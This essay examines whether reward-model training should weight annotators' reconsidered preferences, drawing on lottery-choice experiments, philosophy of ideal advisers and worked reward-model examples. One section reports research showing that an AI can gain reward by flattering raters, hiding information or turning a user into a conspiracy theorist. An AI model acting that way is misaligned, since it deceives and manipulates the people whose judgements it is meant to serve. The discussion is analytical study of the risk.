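Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, outcomes that two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical, so anyone who prefers A should also prefer C. Savage switched from D to C and wrote that "in reversing my preference … I have corrected an error".

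Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. The last column makes A certain, and certainty may be worth paying for. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed fortune, while someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 would probably have expected to win nothing anyway.

The choices alone can't settle who was right. *On rereading Savage* (2021) uses them to show what the axioms imply, not to dismiss the axioms. Savage's revision of his own choices doesn't settle it either, because he first redrew the gambles to separate the shared outcomes from the rest, and the new format alone may have changed his mind.

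### People who keep their choices

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make a pair of Allais choices, read an argument for the opposite position, and choose again. Few changed their answers, and the combination Allais had defended remained the most common. Economists have often cited this as evidence that people who violate Savage's axiom do so deliberately, but the sample was tiny and no money was at stake.

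In a 2024 paper, Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. Participants whose first choices had obeyed the sure-thing principle read Allais's argument against it, and those whose choices had broken it read Savage's argument for it.

| First choices | Argument they read | People | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the principle | Allais's | 87 | 33 (38%) |
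| Broke the principle | Savage's | 60 | 32 (53%) |

Before the arguments, 60 people broke the principle. Afterwards 61 did, although many of them were different people. Random switching doesn't explain the changes well. There are two ways to break the principle, and 31 of the 33 people who started breaking it did so in the way Allais had defended. The other two moved to the reverse pattern, which nobody had given them an argument for.

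Humphrey and Kruse concluded that Allais's argument was more persuasive, because 31 people adopted his pattern and only 16 gave it up in favour of Savage's principle. This comparison is misleading because many more people read Allais's argument. Their tables imply that 33 to 42 people started with Allais's pattern, so 38 to 48% of them switched to Savage's principle. Of the people who read Allais's argument, 36% switched to his pattern. On these figures, the two arguments were about equally persuasive.

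According to Herweg and colleagues, a 2025 follow-up by Humphrey and Kruse again found that people often stood by choices that broke the axiom. Neither result shows that such choices are firm preferences, since a good argument moved more than a third of people in either direction. If a developer explains only one side during a review, the revised labels will probably lean towards that side.

### Choosing the rules first

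In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people choose the rules themselves, to avoid arguing with them. Their main experiment had three steps and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

First, participants decided which rules they wanted to follow. The experimenters showed each rule with pictures of coloured circles, without giving amounts or probabilities. A participant who accepted transitivity, for instance, agreed that if she chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C for her. If she declined, she would make that choice herself. Either decision could affect her payment, so she had a reason to accept only rules she trusted.

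The rules included six standard axioms and six absurd opposites. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. Participants accepted the standard axioms about 85% of the time and the absurd rules about 10% of the time, so they weren't just approving every rule they saw or trying to avoid making decisions.

Next, participants made 33 choices between lotteries that paid up to $30, without any rule to help them. Nielsen and Rehbeck took the questions from earlier studies in which people had often broken the axioms. Wanting to follow an axiom evidently didn't help participants follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

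In the last step, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. Of 468 conflicts with the standard axioms, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47%, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

The totals combine very different results for the six axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped axiom | Left conflict |
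|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | Give the same answer to the same question | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Branch independence | Don't change your choice when a part that both options share changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
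| Independence | Don't change your choice when someone mixes the same lottery into both options | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Choose the option with the better chance of reaching every amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In the few remaining cases, participants did both or made changes that still broke the axiom. Conflicts with dominance made up 41% of the total and were repaired least often. With each axiom weighted equally, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom about 57% of the time.

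Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person wouldn't keep it after understanding what the axiom and the choices imply. They take the revisions as evidence that many violations are mistakes in this sense, but don't claim that all are.

Some people, however, will change their choices to fit almost any rule. Participants who had accepted an absurd rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it in 20% of conflicts. People who accept absurd rules may be unusual, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also separately examined participants who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite. These participants changed their choices to fit the axiom 40% of the time and to fit its opposite 19% of the time. A general willingness to follow rules could therefore explain almost half of the changes they made to fit the axiom.

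Leaving a conflict alone is just as hard to interpret. The person might like the axiom in general but want an exception here, or they might not be bothered to change anything. In a version of the experiment where participants paid $1 to choose for themselves, they accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of conflicts unchanged the first time they reviewed one for a given axiom and 65% the last time, which looks a lot like fatigue.

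Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested the independence axiom online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its absurd opposite equally often. Those who did worse on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses problems with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to change their choices than to drop the axiom (36% versus 17%). People with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If breaking independence were a mistake that careful thought exposes, the better scorers should have sided with the axiom more than the worse scorers did.

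One online participant wrote that the choices that violated the axiom were the ones "that troubled me most to choose", and that they had switched all of those choices. For someone like this, the axiom may work as a tie-breaker when neither option is clearly better. The revision would then be sincere, but the first choice would have reflected a weak preference rather than a mistake.

### The results axiom by axiom

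Many researchers have used the pooled result to support broad claims. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, examined 86 later papers that cite the experiment and found that 55 use it to interpret violations as mistakes or to show that people will revise them. They then reanalysed the original data separately for each axiom, calculating

repair rate = (violations before review − violations after changing choices) / violations before review

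for each person who had accepted and broken a rule. They compared the rate for each axiom with the rate for its opposite, so that a general tendency to follow rules wouldn't count in the axiom's favour. People repaired violations of the axiom significantly more often for only two of the six: transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

Bayle and colleagues infer that people see violations as mistakes only for these two axioms, but the study recorded too few conflicts to support that conclusion for some of the others. Participants had only 7 conflicts with the opposite of consistency, 8 with the opposite of branch independence and 16 with the opposite of dominance, so even a large difference can fail to reach significance. There is little sign that people rejected consistency, since they changed their choices to fit it 79% of the time and never simply dropped it. Branch independence also passes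 the test under Nielsen and Rehbeck's original statistical method.

The result for the independence axiom is more secure. The online experiment had 471 conflicts with the axiom and 216 with its opposite, and participants were no more willing to repair one kind than the other.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans that tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that people break in the attraction effect. Participants who had accepted the axiom and broken it repaired 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule.

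The replication confirms the difference, but at a much lower level. In the original laboratory data, the same measure gives repair rates of about 71% for the axiom and 17% for its opposite. Inattention may be one reason, since 51% of the online participants accepted the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the laboratory. The researchers had also changed most of the lotteries so that each conflict could be repaired separately. Even for the axiom with the best evidence, most violations remained after the online review.

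Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains why people correct some violations but not others. Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives involve comparing whole options. Dominance, independence and branch independence, at least as Nielsen and Rehbeck presented them, involve mixtures of lotteries, and people may accept such a rule without seeing how it applies to their choices. But Bayle and colleagues also describe violations of independence as a rejection of the axiom. The two explanations conflict, because people can't reject a rule on its merits if they don't understand it.

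Whether an inconsistent choice is a mistake may depend as much on the particular lotteries as on the axiom it violates. In two of the three tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better than the others, so a cycle was probably a slip that was easy to spot. When the options are closer in value, a cycle is more likely to reflect something the person cares about.

### Giving people a reason to refuse

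Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original procedure had favoured the axioms, because standard axioms look sensible next to absurd ones and the pictures showed no reason to break them. They ran their own version in Bonn and reported it most recently in February 2026. Participants saw only four standard axioms, which the researchers called "choice assistants" instead of rules.

They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms, namely to avoid regret, in the everyday sense of wishing they had chosen differently. A computer drew a number from 1 to 100, and participants could see what each option would pay for every number. In one set of three lotteries, the payments were:

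| Lottery | Numbers 1–40 | Numbers 41–70 | Numbers 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone choosing between X and Y may pick Y, to avoid getting €5 when Y would have paid €14. Between Y and Z, they may pick Z, to avoid getting €3 when Z would have paid €9. Between Z and X, they may pick X, because getting €9 when X would have paid €24 would hurt most. The three choices form a cycle, but the person had the same kind of reason for each. In an earlier experiment with amounts half as large, in pounds, 21 of 100 people made these three choices.

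For the review, Herweg and colleagues showed every participant all their choices relating to an axiom at once, including participants who had declined the axiom and those who had never broken it. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and making choices that fitted it, and intentional if the person ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it.

Excluding the absurd rules, participants accepted the axioms 61% of the time on average, from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. Counting each person's choices on one axiom as a case, the study's percentages imply about 380 cases with a violation before the review. Of these, 44% were intentional, 19% were mistakes and 37% were unclear, for instance because the person accepted the axiom but kept breaking it. Excluding the unclear cases, about 70% were intentional.

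| Axiom | Intentional, all participants | Intentional, only those who first accepted the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | about 44% |
| Consistency | 75% | about 44% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

The percentages in this table exclude the unclear cases. Counting only people who had first accepted the axiom, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, lowers the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. Mistakes then outnumber intentional violations for every axiom except branch independence, although the difference is statistically significant only for dominance.

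### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the gap between the two experiments therefore comes from which participants get to revise. Suppose a participant declines branch independence, makes the Allais choices and keeps them when she reviews her answers. Those choices break branch independence, because the two problems differ only in the prize on the shared tickets. Nielsen and Rehbeck would not have shown her the conflict, so she wouldn't appear in their results. Herweg and colleagues would count her as breaking the axiom on purpose.

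Excluding someone who declined the axiom and left her conflicting choices unchanged omits a person who may well reject it, but including her risks misclassifying her as breaking it intentionally. She may have declined the axiom because she likes to make her own decisions, and then left her choices alone because she was tired. She would be classified as breaking it intentionally unless she changed her choices and accepted the axiom, in which case she would count as having made a mistake. In roughly 70% of the intentional cases, people had declined the axiom from the start.

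Results from an extra group of 112 participants suggest that this inertia matters. They saw only the overall chance of each amount, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study. In this format, the tests of consistency repeated the same question, and 27% of people answered differently at least once. Herweg and colleagues classify 71% of the clear cases as intentional. Regret can't explain why someone would want to answer the same question in two different ways. Some people may have been indifferent or liked to vary their choices, but others had probably just declined the axiom and moved on.

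This group's results also show that making regret visible wasn't the main reason so many violations were intentional. The intentional share was 83% for transitivity and 87% for branch independence, about as high as when participants could see what each option would pay for every number. Regret could still have influenced people's first choices, but the difference between the two studies' conclusions must largely have another cause.

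Dominance was the exception. One problem offered a choice between these lotteries:

- Better: 38% chance of nothing, 42% chance of €9, 20% chance of €30
- Worse: 42% chance of nothing, 38% chance of €9, 20% chance of €30

In the original format, the better lottery paid nothing on 20 of the 100 numbers, and the worse one paid €30 on those same 20. About half of the participants chose the worse lottery in at least one of two such problems. Nobody did in the extra group, which saw only the overall chances. The original format reveals a reason for regret, but it also makes the better lottery harder to recognise, because people have to add up the chances themselves. So we can't tell from these choices how many people would knowingly accept worse odds to avoid regret.

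The effects of the remaining differences are harder to separate because Herweg and colleagues removed the absurd rules, renamed the axioms, explained some of them more precisely and changed the review all at once. Any of these changes could have lowered acceptance. Their consistency axiom was also broader than Nielsen and Rehbeck's, since it covered lotteries with the same overall chances but different payments for particular numbers. Someone could agree that they should answer the same question the same way and still reject the broader axiom.

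Humphrey and Kruse's experiment differs from both in giving people an explicit argument about their choice. An argument can make a difficult axiom easier to understand, which should help if complexity prevents people from repairing inconsistent choices. But it can also persuade someone who had no firm view. Some participants moved toward the axiom and others away from it, so better explanations wouldn't necessarily lead people to follow it.

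### The conflicts people want to repair

People most reliably want to undo the influence of an irrelevant third option, and few seem to want a poor alternative to decide between two better ones. They undid that influence in the laboratory and, less often, in the online replication. Gaudeul and Crosetto's petrol buyers largely did so unprompted.

The evidence on cycles is more mixed. Participants usually repaired them in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, and the students planning for retirement usually agreed to rank their options. Both groups may have been correcting slips, or choices they had no strong reason to defend. Herweg and colleagues found that people kept more cycles than they repaired when each choice could avoid a different regret. The annotator who compared the three replies about the loan also had a separate reason for each choice, so a developer shouldn't assume she regards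 her cycle as a mistake.

People seem to readily correct contradictory answers to the same question when they have already agreed that their answers should match, though the high repair rate comes from only 52 conflicts. In both experiments, people also accept dominance more than any other axiom, and they follow it when they can see which option is better. Developers may prevent more dominance violations by making the comparison clearer than by asking annotators to revise their choices.

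The Allais choices are the weakest case for a general policy of correcting inconsistent choices. Some people change them, as Savage did, but others keep them after reading his argument, and some adopt them after reading Allais's. An annotator might similarly prefer a cautious answer when it guarantees that nothing will go wrong, and a bolder one when some risk remains either way. Asking her to make those choices consistent would assume that the guarantee shouldn't matter to her.

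## Why a reconsidered preference might deserve more weight

A developer who trains on reconsidered judgements needs a reason to trust the second answer over the first. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A reward model should capture what people want from a system, which may differ from the option they pick first.
2. When someone's answers break a rule she accepts, at least one of them misstates what she wants.
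3. The answer she keeps after seeing the conflict is closer to what she wants.
4. The improvement is worth its cost.

### Liking a reply and wanting it

A parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a feverish child. A hurried annotator may pick the more confident of two replies, but the parent wants the correct dose. It is hard to argue that a reward model should learn from first reactions to questions like this.

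The case for reconsidered preferences is much weaker for a joke or a birthday greeting. Users read these replies once, about as quickly as annotators do, and a joke fails if it is funny only on reflection. For these replies, an annotator's first judgement is probably a better guide to users' reactions than her reconsidered one.

A difference between quick and considered answers doesn't show which one to believe. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a field experiment in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most would have been hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack. The time of day seems a poor reason to choose differently, but that doesn't settle whether an apple or a Mars bar is the better choice.

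Overriding first reactions can also be paternalistic. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right about the child's diet, but the child isn't making a mistake in wanting a real pleasure. An annotator who reviews her judgement is usually judging on behalf of strangers, though the review may seem less paternalistic because she changes her own answer. If she decides on reflection that warmth is a distraction, the chatbot becomes colder for users who liked the warmth and never reconsidered it.

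Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, want strong evidence before anyone overrules a free choice. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information as the person, fully knew the person's aims and reasoned perfectly would choose differently. They consider wrongly flagging a good choice worse than missing a bad one. A developer who took the same view would replace a first judgement only when a review gave clear evidence of error.

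### When the rule is at fault

If an annotator accepts transitivity but her choices form a cycle, something seems to have gone wrong, but the conflict doesn't show where. Infante and colleagues make this point with a 1990 experiment on coffee mugs. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. These figures don't show whether the first price was too low or the second too high.

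The rule may be wrong for her. People can accept a rule before they see what it forbids, and some participants in the lottery experiments dropped the rule when they found out. She may also have no preference between two of the replies. If the form doesn't allow ties, she can pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without misstating anything.

Bernheim and colleagues distinguish several ways a decision can go wrong. An annotator may misunderstand a reply, for example by missing a line that recommends taking a medicine with alcohol. She may understand both replies but fail to pick the one that best serves her aims. Or she may have the wrong aims, though Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove this. They argue that when someone claims a person has the wrong aims, the claim often turns out to be about a consequence that person overlooked.

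We therefore have the strongest grounds for calling a choice a mistake when one option is better by some standard other than the annotator's taste. Infante and colleagues accept that households make a mistake when complicated tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for identical energy. Choosing between two replies that are identical except that one gets a date wrong is similar. Choosing between a warm reply and a short one is different, because no fact about the replies makes one better.

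### Which rules carry over from lotteries

Most of the evidence on reconsidered choices comes from experiments with lotteries, and some of the rules they tested have little to do with chatbot replies.

| Rule | Does it apply to chatbot replies? |
|---|---|
| Give the same answer to the same question | Yes, unless the replies are equally good |
| Ignore an irrelevant third option | Usually, but a third reply may expose an error in one of the others |
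| Choose an option that is better in every way | Yes, for example when one reply corrects an error in the other and is otherwise identical |
| Avoid cycles | Yes, if the system needs a ranking, though each choice may have a good reason behind it |
| Treat mixed or multi-stage lotteries consistently | Rarely, because replies don't come with stated chances |

Herweg and colleagues' participants could see what the other lottery would have paid, so regret gave them a reason to choose in a cycle. A chatbot user normally sees one reply and never learns what the alternative was, so an annotator choosing on the user's behalf has less reason to consider regret, and therefore less reason to choose in a cycle.

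A standard argument against cyclic preferences loses its force here. It holds that someone with such preferences would keep paying small sums to exchange one option for another until she had lost a lot of money. But annotators aren't trading replies, and Infante and colleagues point out that a person who refuses every exchange avoids this loss, even though no ranking fits her choices. The remaining argument against cycles is practical, because when all three replies in a cycle are available, the chatbot has to send one of them, and the cycle gives it no way to choose.

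Training does reintroduce rules about chance. Maximising average reward treats a certain score of 5 as equal to an even chance of 4 or 6. Annotators who compared only finished replies never said they were indifferent between the two.

### Is there a consistent preference to recover?

Anyone who says that a reconsidered answer is closer to what the annotator wants seems to assume that the annotator wanted something definite all along. Many behavioural economists make a similar assumption. They treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention and information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

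One argument for giving reconsidered preferences more weight involves a procedure much like an annotator's review. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. They thought interviews would reduce such conflicts, because the interviewer can ask the patient to reconsider. For cases where that is impossible, they proposed correcting the answers with a statistical model, taking expected utility theory as the right standard.

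Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In their example, Joe chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with an imagined SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limits on knowledge, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still have no way to decide which matters more. If so, he can take whichever is more prominent without breaking any principle of sound reasoning, and removing Joe's limitations hasn't uncovered a consistent preference.

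Infante and colleagues interpret Savage's change of mind in the same way. Savage settled his two conflicting choices by asking himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He apparently felt surer about this third choice, so he let it decide the other two. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but no reason to think that his line of reflection led to the one correct answer.

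Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argued that health and appearance then matter more to Joe than sweets, and that we can infer from his own aims and regrets that he would prefer the fruit if he were thinking clearly.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answer that Joe's regrets also depend on context. In front of the mirror he regrets buying the cake, but if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

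Hausman's reply works best when an annotator prefers one thing as a means to another. If she wants the child to get a safe dose and then notices that the confident reply gets the dose wrong, she can work out which reply she should have chosen. But when warmth conflicts with brevity, she may have no further aim to decide by, and the review may create her preference rather than reveal it.

A preference that she forms during the review could still deserve more weight if she formed it with more of the relevant reasons in mind. This claim is weaker and easier to defend than the claim that she has discovered what she always wanted. But it holds only if the review made her think about the replies, rather than just making her uncomfortable about contradicting herself.

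A person's confidence won't reliably show which answer is better. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim and colleagues found that participants often reported low confidence without thinking they could have chosen better. Some were unsure how the choice would turn out, some found the options almost equally good, and some didn't know what should matter.

### Asking a better-informed self

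In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a far more ambitious kind of reconsideration, in which what is good for a person is defined by what an idealised version of that person would want for them. This is an ideal-adviser account. In the central passage, quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton imagines turning an ordinary person, A, into A+, who has "complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his environment" and makes no mistakes in working out how to achieve his aims. A+ then considers what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual situation.

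The last step avoids an error called the conditional fallacy. A+ already knows everything, so he has no use for a chatbot that answers factual questions. If A's good were whatever A+ wants for himself, the chatbot would be no good to A either. A+ therefore has to base his advice on A's actual knowledge and circumstances.

The idea of an ideal adviser gives a clear meaning to the claim that one answer is closer to what a person wants. In the example of the loan to the brother, the adviser would know whether the brother will repay and how the user will react to each reply. But critics doubt that such an adviser is possible or would have any authority. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could take in what all of her possible lives would be like. For instance, the experience of growing up in a closed community includes not knowing how other people live, and someone who remembers many other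 lives can't experience that.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that becoming fully informed might change a person too much for her advice to count. For example, a cautious annotator has no obvious reason to defer to a version of herself who has become reckless from learning about many other lives. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argued that it is difficult for Railton's account to meet all his goals, one of which was to base a person's good on natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

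A review largely avoids these objections because the annotator remains the same person. But it also has little of the ideal adviser's authority, since it shows her only her own earlier answers. Giving her some of the missing facts doesn't always help either. She might decide against lending to the brother after learning that he once gambled away a loan, then change her mind again after learning that he stopped gambling years ago. If she learned only the first fact, she could be further from the ideal adviser's view than when she knew neither.

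### Earlier and later selves

Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which Alice the assistant should obey. They use θ to stand for a person's state of mind, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences, and they let the reward for each event depend on it:

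total reward = sum of R_θ(event) over all events.

A developer has to decide whose state of mind to put in the formula. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, including these four:

| Whose evaluation counts | Argument for it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | The AI has no direct reason to change her preferences | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The person at each moment | She is the one living through it | The AI can gain by making her easier to please |
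| The person at the end | People often refine their views over time | The AI can ignore everything she objected to earlier |
| One privileged version of her | That version may be the right judge | Somebody has to choose it |

They illustrate the danger with Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. After three exposures the total is −100 + 100 + 100, or 100. A system that uses Bob's evaluation at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. One that uses his final evaluation has a reason to convert him even if it plans only one step ahead, because the converted Bob approves of the first exposure too.

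Favouring the earlier self is risky too. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the great ambition of his life in becoming a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues find problems with all eight answers. The most cautious one lets the AI act only in ways that every self the person could become would consider at least as good as doing nothing, which often prevents it from acting at all.

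Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to using a person's final evaluation, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. A model can then learn to win approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Adding a review moves the judgement later, after the review has influenced the annotator too. The new answer may be better, but the change alone can't show that. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical example can describe harmful or welcome influence, depending on the story that goes with it.

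Asking annotators before they begin whether they want to see any contradictions in their judgements would give them an early say in whether those judgements are reviewed. Nielsen and Rehbeck did something similar by letting people select the rules they wanted their choices to follow before they made any. But agreeing to a review doesn't mean agreeing to every way it could be worded.

When an annotator breaks a cycle of three by changing one answer, a developer can't stay neutral by training only on the two answers that didn't change, because those two already imply her reconsidered ranking. In the loan example, dropping the comparison between B and C leaves the answers that put C above A and A above B, which together give the annotator's ranking after the review.

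### Accuracy, warmth and brevity

A user asks what to feed her old dog, who has kidney disease. An annotator compares three replies, which we can score from 1 (worst) to 3 (best) on each quality.

| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Short | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gentle | 1 | 3 | 2 |

She chooses whichever reply is better on two of the three qualities, so she prefers Detailed to Short for its accuracy and warmth, Short to Gentle for its accuracy and brevity, and Gentle to Detailed for its warmth and brevity. These choices form a cycle even though she applies the same sensible rule each time.

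Whether the cycle contains an error depends on how much each quality matters to her. If she would accept a fixed set of weights, we can multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.

| What counts double | Detailed | Short | Gentle | Her mistaken choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 | None |
| Accuracy | 9 | 8 | 7 | Gentle over Detailed |
| Warmth | 8 | 7 | 9 | Short over Gentle |
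| Brevity | 7 | 9 | 8 | Detailed over Short |

If the annotator weights the qualities equally, the replies are equally good. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on her cycle gives them equal scores, which is correct in this case, and pressing her for a ranking on review would add a distinction she doesn't make. If one quality counts double, one of her choices was a mistake, and which one depends on the quality. Her weights can't be inferred from her three choices.

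As in the loan example, reversing any one of the three choices would break the cycle, so during the review she needs to find a reason for changing one in particular. She might say that accuracy should count most because the wrong food could harm the dog. That reason supports changing only her choice of Gentle over Detailed. If she reverses a choice at random to remove the contradiction, she has only a one-in-three chance of making the same correction.

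She may also have no fixed weights. Infante and colleagues argue that shifts in attention can fully explain why someone's choices vary, without assuming that one pattern of attention is correct. She might focus on length when comparing Gentle with Detailed, and on accuracy when comparing Detailed with Short. None of her choices would then be a mistake, but the chatbot would still have to send one reply.

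Infante and colleagues allow for this kind of practical need. An economist's model of unemployment may require every job seeker to have one home address, although some people have two and others have none. The economist can assign addresses somewhat arbitrarily, as long as nobody mistakes them for hidden facts about where people live. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation. A reward model with a single score similarly forces annotators' answers into a ranking. The developer may need that ranking, but that doesn't make an annotator's cyclic preferences a mistake.

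### When the improvement is worth having

Reviews take annotators' time, so the developer also needs to know how much the changed answers improve the data. Suppose a review of 100 judgements changes 10 of them. If 7 changes improve the answer and 3 make it worse, the net gain is 4 better judgements. If the changes split evenly, the review has no net benefit.

Counting how many preferences change can also overstate the benefit of reconsidering them. If two replies are almost equally good, correcting the choice between them makes little difference to users. Users can gain most when a poor choice could do real harm, as with the child's medicine or the dog's food. In many of those cases, though, the developer could have a pharmacist or a vet check the facts instead of asking an annotator to reconsider her preferences.

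## How to tell principled revision from drift

To count how many changes in a review were improvements, a developer needs a way to recognise an improvement. When no fact can settle which reply is better, the developer has to look at how the annotator came to change her answer. A revision is principled if she changes her answer for a reason she accepts and the change doesn't depend on arbitrary features of the procedure. It is drift if her answer changes because of the procedure, fatigue or suggestion, without a reason she would accept.

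Philosophers who write about changes in people's values face a larger version of this problem, because a person may judge a change differently before and after it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some changes of values are legitimate and others are not. We can tell some of these cases apart by judging how the change happened, without first deciding which values are better. Suppose one annotator comes to like plain prose after weeks of comparing replies, and another comes to like it because her supervisor humiliates anyone who doesn't. The process went wrong in the second case, whether or not plain prose is better.

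### Four conditions

A revision is principled if it meets these conditions:

1. The annotator accepts the reason for it.
2. The result doesn't depend on arbitrary features of the procedure.
3. It lasts.
4. It extends to new cases.

An annotator who revises her answer should accept the way she reached the new one as well as the reason she gives for it. Most people would be happy to change their minds by learning something but unhappy to do so through subliminal messages or addiction. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) uses the term "preference-change preferences" for such views about how one's preferences should form. A developer can tell the annotator afterwards how the review worked and ask whether she still wants the change.

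Her consent at that point is useful evidence but doesn't settle the matter. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people can be manipulated even when they know about it and understand how it works. A mild dislike of the procedure also shouldn't cancel a firm preference. If she found the review annoying but is certain that a child's dose of medicine must be right, her new answer should stand.

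A feature of the procedure is arbitrary if the rater would agree that it has no bearing on which reply is better. Examples are the side of the screen a reply appears on, which choice the page highlights, and who asks the questions. A true and relevant fact isn't arbitrary, even if she would never have learned it without the review.

A lasting revision can still change if the rater later finds a good reason. But if she no longer gives her new answer three weeks later and nothing has happened in between, it probably wasn't worth training on. The last condition, that the revision applies to similar cases, follows from having a reason. If accuracy matters more than warmth in one conversation because a mistake could hurt someone, that also holds in other conversations where a mistake could hurt someone.

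Greater consistency does not by itself meet any of these conditions. An annotator who ranks three replies by drawing them from a hat produces a perfectly consistent ranking. But the order is random, and she has no reason for it. Another draw next week would probably produce a different order, and the ranking doesn't help predict what she would think of a fourth reply.

### A repaired cycle

A badly designed review can work much like the hat. Suppose a hundred annotators all prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a Bradley–Terry model gives the three replies equal scores. The developer shows each annotator her three choices and highlights "C over A" as the odd one out. That label is arbitrary, because reversing any one of the three choices would break the cycle. Seventy annotators reverse the highlighted choice, 15 reverse "A over B", and 15 reverse "B over C".

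| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgements | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| After the review | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| Predicted by the new scores | 70% | 70% | 85% |

The fitted scores must match the number of comparisons each reply wins. A wins 85% of its comparisons with B and 70% of those with C, and B's score falls midway between the other two. If g is the gap between neighbouring scores, then

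σ(g) + σ(2g) = 0.85 + 0.70 = 1.55,

which gives g ≈ 0.86. The reward model now ranks A first, B second and C last.

The review has gone well by the usual measures. Every annotator has a consistent ranking, and the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55. The scores give the developer a winner, although they still fit the pooled choices rather badly, since they predict the largest majority for A over C, where the actual majority is smallest.

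If the page had highlighted "A over B" and the annotators had responded in the same way, B would have come first. If it had highlighted "B over C", C would have come first. Consistency, loss and the gaps between scores would be the same in all three versions, so the developer could not tell from these figures that the page designer's choice of highlight had determined the winner.

### Testing the review

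One way to test a review is to include placebos, pairs of answers that already agree. Students in the retirement study revised these 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for conflicting pairs. But Benjamin and colleagues told students whether their two answers conflicted or matched, so a student who wanted to look consistent could easily tell which answers to leave alone.

A stricter placebo for the repaired cycle would highlight one choice for annotators whose three choices already form a consistent ranking. If many annotators reverse the highlighted choice, the highlight itself is prompting reversals. This placebo would still miss any pressure that people feel only when they see a real contradiction.

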